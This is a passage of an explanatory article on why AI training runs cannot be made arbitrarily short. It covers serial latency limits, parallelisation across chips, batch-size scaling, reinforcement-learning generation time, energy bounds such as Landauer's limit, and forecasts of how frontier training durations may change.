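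With today's delays, the run would take more than 300 seconds even with unlimited chips. Fitting 93,000 steps into a second would leave 27 nanoseconds for each multiplication. Light travels eight metres in that time, so chips that share a layer would have to sit within a few metres of one another.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph thought that anything like current technology might cut delays tenfold at most. Even then, a run would take about half a minute.

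Current runs are far from these limits. Each chip has so much arithmetic to do that each matrix multiplication takes 1 to 10 milliseconds, and a few microseconds of delay hardly matter.

For very small networks, however, the delays matter a lot, which helps explain why Karpathy's laptop beat an A100 at the digit task. Each update of that network takes about 11 multiplications at 4.5 microseconds each, or about 50 microseconds. The chip is idle for nearly all of that time because a single image needs little arithmetic. With one image per update, the full run would take at least eight seconds.

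### How large a three-month run can get

Chips start losing time to moving data long before a run reaches its minimum length. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered four ways of dividing the work, in which chips take different examples, different pieces of a weight matrix, different layers or, in a mixture-of-experts model, different experts.

Every way of dividing the work among chips has a drawback. If chips take different layers, for example, those with later layers have to wait for those with earlier ones. Developers reduce the waiting by cutting the batch into small pieces, so that different chips can work on different pieces at the same time. But the smaller the pieces, the less arithmetic a chip does each time it fetches a weight from memory. An H100 working with 8-bit numbers needs matrices about 900 numbers wide and high to keep its arithmetic circuits busy.

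Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated many combinations of the four and looked for the fastest. For a three-month run on H100s, utilisation starts to fall substantially at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, about 40 times the size of the largest known run. Above about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, the run can't finish in three months at all. The first limit moves a long way if the assumptions change:

| Assumption | Largest efficient three-month run in FLOP |
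|---|---|
| H100s with ordinary connections | 2 × 10^28 |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10^29 |
| Fast links between all chips instead of groups of eight | 4 × 10^29 |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10^31 |
| Ordinary H100s, but much faster growth in batch size | 3 × 10^33 |

The last row uses a relationship that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported, in which the batch size grows roughly as the cube root of training compute. The other rows use the sixth root. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered the faster growth rather optimistic, and nobody has tested either relationship near these sizes. The simulation also assumes that chips never fail.

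The upper limit on a run's arithmetic grows with the square of the training time. A run twice as long has time for twice as many steps, so it can train on twice as much text. Under Chinchilla scaling, doubling the text also means doubling the number of weights, which quadruples the arithmetic.

By the same rule, and with the same batch size, depth and delays, the largest run that fits into one second is about 4 × 10^17 FLOP, slightly less than AlexNet used in 2012. That is enough to train a language model with about 55 million weights. A real model of that size would have fewer layers, which would make each step faster, but it could use only smaller batches, so it would need more steps.

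### Attempts to loosen the limits

Some newer training methods make better use of large batches. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), from the company Essential AI, compares AdamW with Muon, the method that came out of the NanoGPT speedrun. The company trained models with 500 million weights using 13 batch sizes, from 128,000 to 16 million tokens, on 8 to 128 chips. Muon reached the same loss as AdamW in less time with the same number of chips, or in the same time with fewer chips.

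Muon's advantage over AdamW didn't shrink as the batches grew. To reach one particular loss, models with one, two and four billion weights all needed about 2 billion more tokens with AdamW than with Muon. Muon therefore gives developers more room to shorten a run by adding chips, although the tests don't show whether this holds for models hundreds of times larger.

Chips can also exchange results less often. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) describes a method called SparseLoCo, in which each group of chips takes 15 steps on its own before sending a compressed update to the others. In a test with eight groups and slow, internet-like connections, it reached the final loss of an earlier method, DiLoCo, about two hours sooner. The method reduces the time chips spend communicating, but each group still has to take its steps in order.

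A shortage of good text, however, could make extra chips less useful. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that models that go through the same text many times learn best with smaller batches than usual. In one example, a model with 1.5 billion weights trained on a collection of only a billion tokens. Even with a deadline, a small batch on fewer GPUs could give a better result than a large batch on more.

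### Why reinforcement learning adds waiting time

In pre-training, the text already exists, so the network can process every token of a passage at the same time. In reinforcement learning, the model first has to write its attempt at a task, and it can't write a token until it has written the one before.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) gives an example with a 96-layer model and a passage of 32,768 tokens. If the passage already exists, the model can process it in 96 consecutive steps, one per layer. If the model has to write it, it must go through all 96 layers for every token, which takes 3,145,728 steps.

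At two multiplications per layer and 9 microseconds per multiplication, writing the passage takes at least 57 seconds. A run that waited for attempts of this length before each of 1,000 updates would take almost 16 hours, even with unlimited chips. By comparison, 1,000 pre-training updates could take as little as four seconds.

More chips can produce more attempts at once, but they can't make a single attempt shorter than this minimum. They still help because reinforcement learning can benefit from very large batches, as the Dota example suggests. A larger batch can help even on the same hardware. According to *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), the time to generate attempts can grow more slowly than the batch, while the work of learning from them grows about in proportion to it. The larger batch shortens the run only if the model doesn't need too many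 extra attempts to reach the same score.

Developers can also keep the chips busy by training the model on attempts made by a slightly older version of it, but the model then learns from mistakes it might no longer make. Some tasks involve waiting for something other than the model, such as a long computer program or a laboratory experiment, and faster AI chips do little to shorten that wait.

### Energy and the limits of conventional chips

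An H100 does up to 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 50 million kilowatt-hours if the chips drew full power throughout. A 100-megawatt site could supply that in three weeks. Supplying it in one second would take about 180 trillion watts, roughly nine times the rate at which the whole world uses energy, and the chips would turn all of it into heat.

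More efficient chips would reduce the power needed, but the current trend can't last until 2080. If efficiency kept doubling every two years from the H100's release in 2022, an operation in 2080 would use about 1.3 × 10^−21 joules. Erasing a single bit at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10^−21 joules or so, a minimum known as Landauer's limit, and a conventional circuit erases many bits in one 16-bit multiplication.

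The point at which conventional chips will stop improving is much less certain. Forecasters sometimes suggest that chips could still become a thousand times more efficient, though this is only a rough guess. At the current pace, they would reach that limit by the early 2040s. The one-second run would then need 180 billion watts, more than a third of average US electricity consumption.

Designers can save energy by running chips more slowly and using more of them. This works well for a month-long run, but it slows each serial step, so it is the wrong choice for a very short one. In theory, reversible circuits could use less energy than Landauer's limit because they avoid erasing information, but so far they exist only as very small laboratory devices.

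### The rising cost of better results

*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) used 1,058 research papers to study how much computing it took to improve results. In image recognition, computing grew with about the ninth power of performance, so halving the error rate took roughly 500 times as much computing. The likely range for the exponent was 7 to 14. The theoretical minimum was 4, at which halving the error rate would take 16 times as much computing.

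If computation rises with the ninth power, halving the error rate takes 512 times as much of it. With hardware that doubles in speed every 2.4 years, developers would have to wait about 22 years to do this without making the run longer, buying more chips or finding better methods. In practice, they did all three. Thompson and colleagues noted that a leading image network of 2019 trained for about as long as AlexNet, but on about 1,000 of Google's AI chips instead of two GPUs.

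*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* warned that improving deep learning by adding computing power was quickly becoming unaffordable. Even the more optimistic of its two projections required 100,000 times more computing to reach a 5% error rate on ImageNet. But developers proved willing to spend far more than before, and the training compute of the largest known run grew about 1,600-fold from GPT-3 in 2020 to Grok 4 in 2025.

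The warning may still prove right later. In a 2026 essay that draws on a talk by Thompson, MIT FutureTech calculates that spending on frontier training would exceed the output of the world economy by 2040 if it kept growing at its current rate. The essay outlines three possibilities. AI might transform the economy before the money runs out. It might earn enough to support slower but still rapid growth in spending. Or larger runs might stop paying for themselves, and developers would have to wait for cheaper hardware.

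### What would have to change

People have predicted limits like these before. In 1960, Rosenblatt wrote that as networks gained connections, "the burden on a conventional digital computer soon becomes excessive". For years, researchers trained ImageNet networks with much smaller batches than they could have, until a series of experiments raised the batch size from 8,000 to 64,000 images. When clock speeds stopped rising, chip designers turned to chips that do more operations at once.

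This history is encouraging for the limits on energy and data movement, but less so for the limit on serial steps. Many earlier solutions involved doing more work in parallel, and the serial steps are what remain after developers have done that.

New chips could shorten each step, for example by keeping all the weights in memory next to the arithmetic circuits. Thompson and colleagues also listed analogue, optical, brain-like and quantum designs, none of which had displaced GPUs by 2020. To shorten a step, an optical or analogue chip would have to reduce the delay for a whole multiplication, including the messages between chips, not just use less energy per operation.

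Networks could also have fewer, wider layers. Zhang and colleagues found that the useful batch size was about the same whether they enlarged a model by making it wider or deeper. A wide network would therefore need about as many steps as a deep one, and each step could be shorter. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how much performance a large model would lose if it had far fewer layers.

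The biggest gain could come from methods that need less compute, since a smaller model trained on less text needs less arithmetic and fewer steps. The compute needed for today's 10^26-FLOP run would have to fall about 270 million-fold to fit within the one-second limit of about 4 × 10^17 FLOP. That would take 18 years if the compute needed fell threefold a year, or 41 years if it fell 1.6-fold a year.

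A model with only 55 million weights probably can't know as much as today's best models. At 16 bits each, those weights take up 110 megabytes, too little to hold more than a small part of what a frontier model can recall. A small model could look facts up instead, but it would depend on a separate database.

### Two different forecasts

Training a model as capable as today's best will almost certainly become much faster. Suppose a developer always uses 100,000 chips, starting with H100s, and chip speed grows 36% a year. The 10^26-FLOP run would take 29 days at the start, and the table shows how it would change over ten years. The shortest serial time is based on batches of 4 million tokens, 100 blocks and today's delays.

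| Progress in methods | Time for the arithmetic after ten years | Shortest serial time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold a year | 18 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Threefold a year | 2 seconds | 68 seconds |

The run takes at least as long as the longer of the two times, so pre-training would take between about a minute and half an hour. Larger batches would reduce the serial times. With rapid progress in methods, the developer would gain little from buying more chips, because the existing ones would already be idle most of the time. Reinforcement learning could easily take longer than pre-training.

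Developers have so far used faster hardware and better methods to train larger frontier models, and the serial limit gives them another reason to keep future runs long. If a run is close to that limit, doubling its length allows four times as much compute. Cutting it to a second would allow only a tiny model. The prospect of better chips and methods discourages runs longer than about a year, but it is no reason to make them as short as possible.

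Frontier runs will therefore probably keep taking weeks or months as long as larger runs produce better models. They could become much shorter if extra compute stopped improving results, as in the least optimistic of MIT FutureTech's three possibilities. Developers could then use faster hardware to finish sooner, although they might prefer to buy fewer chips and wait just as long.
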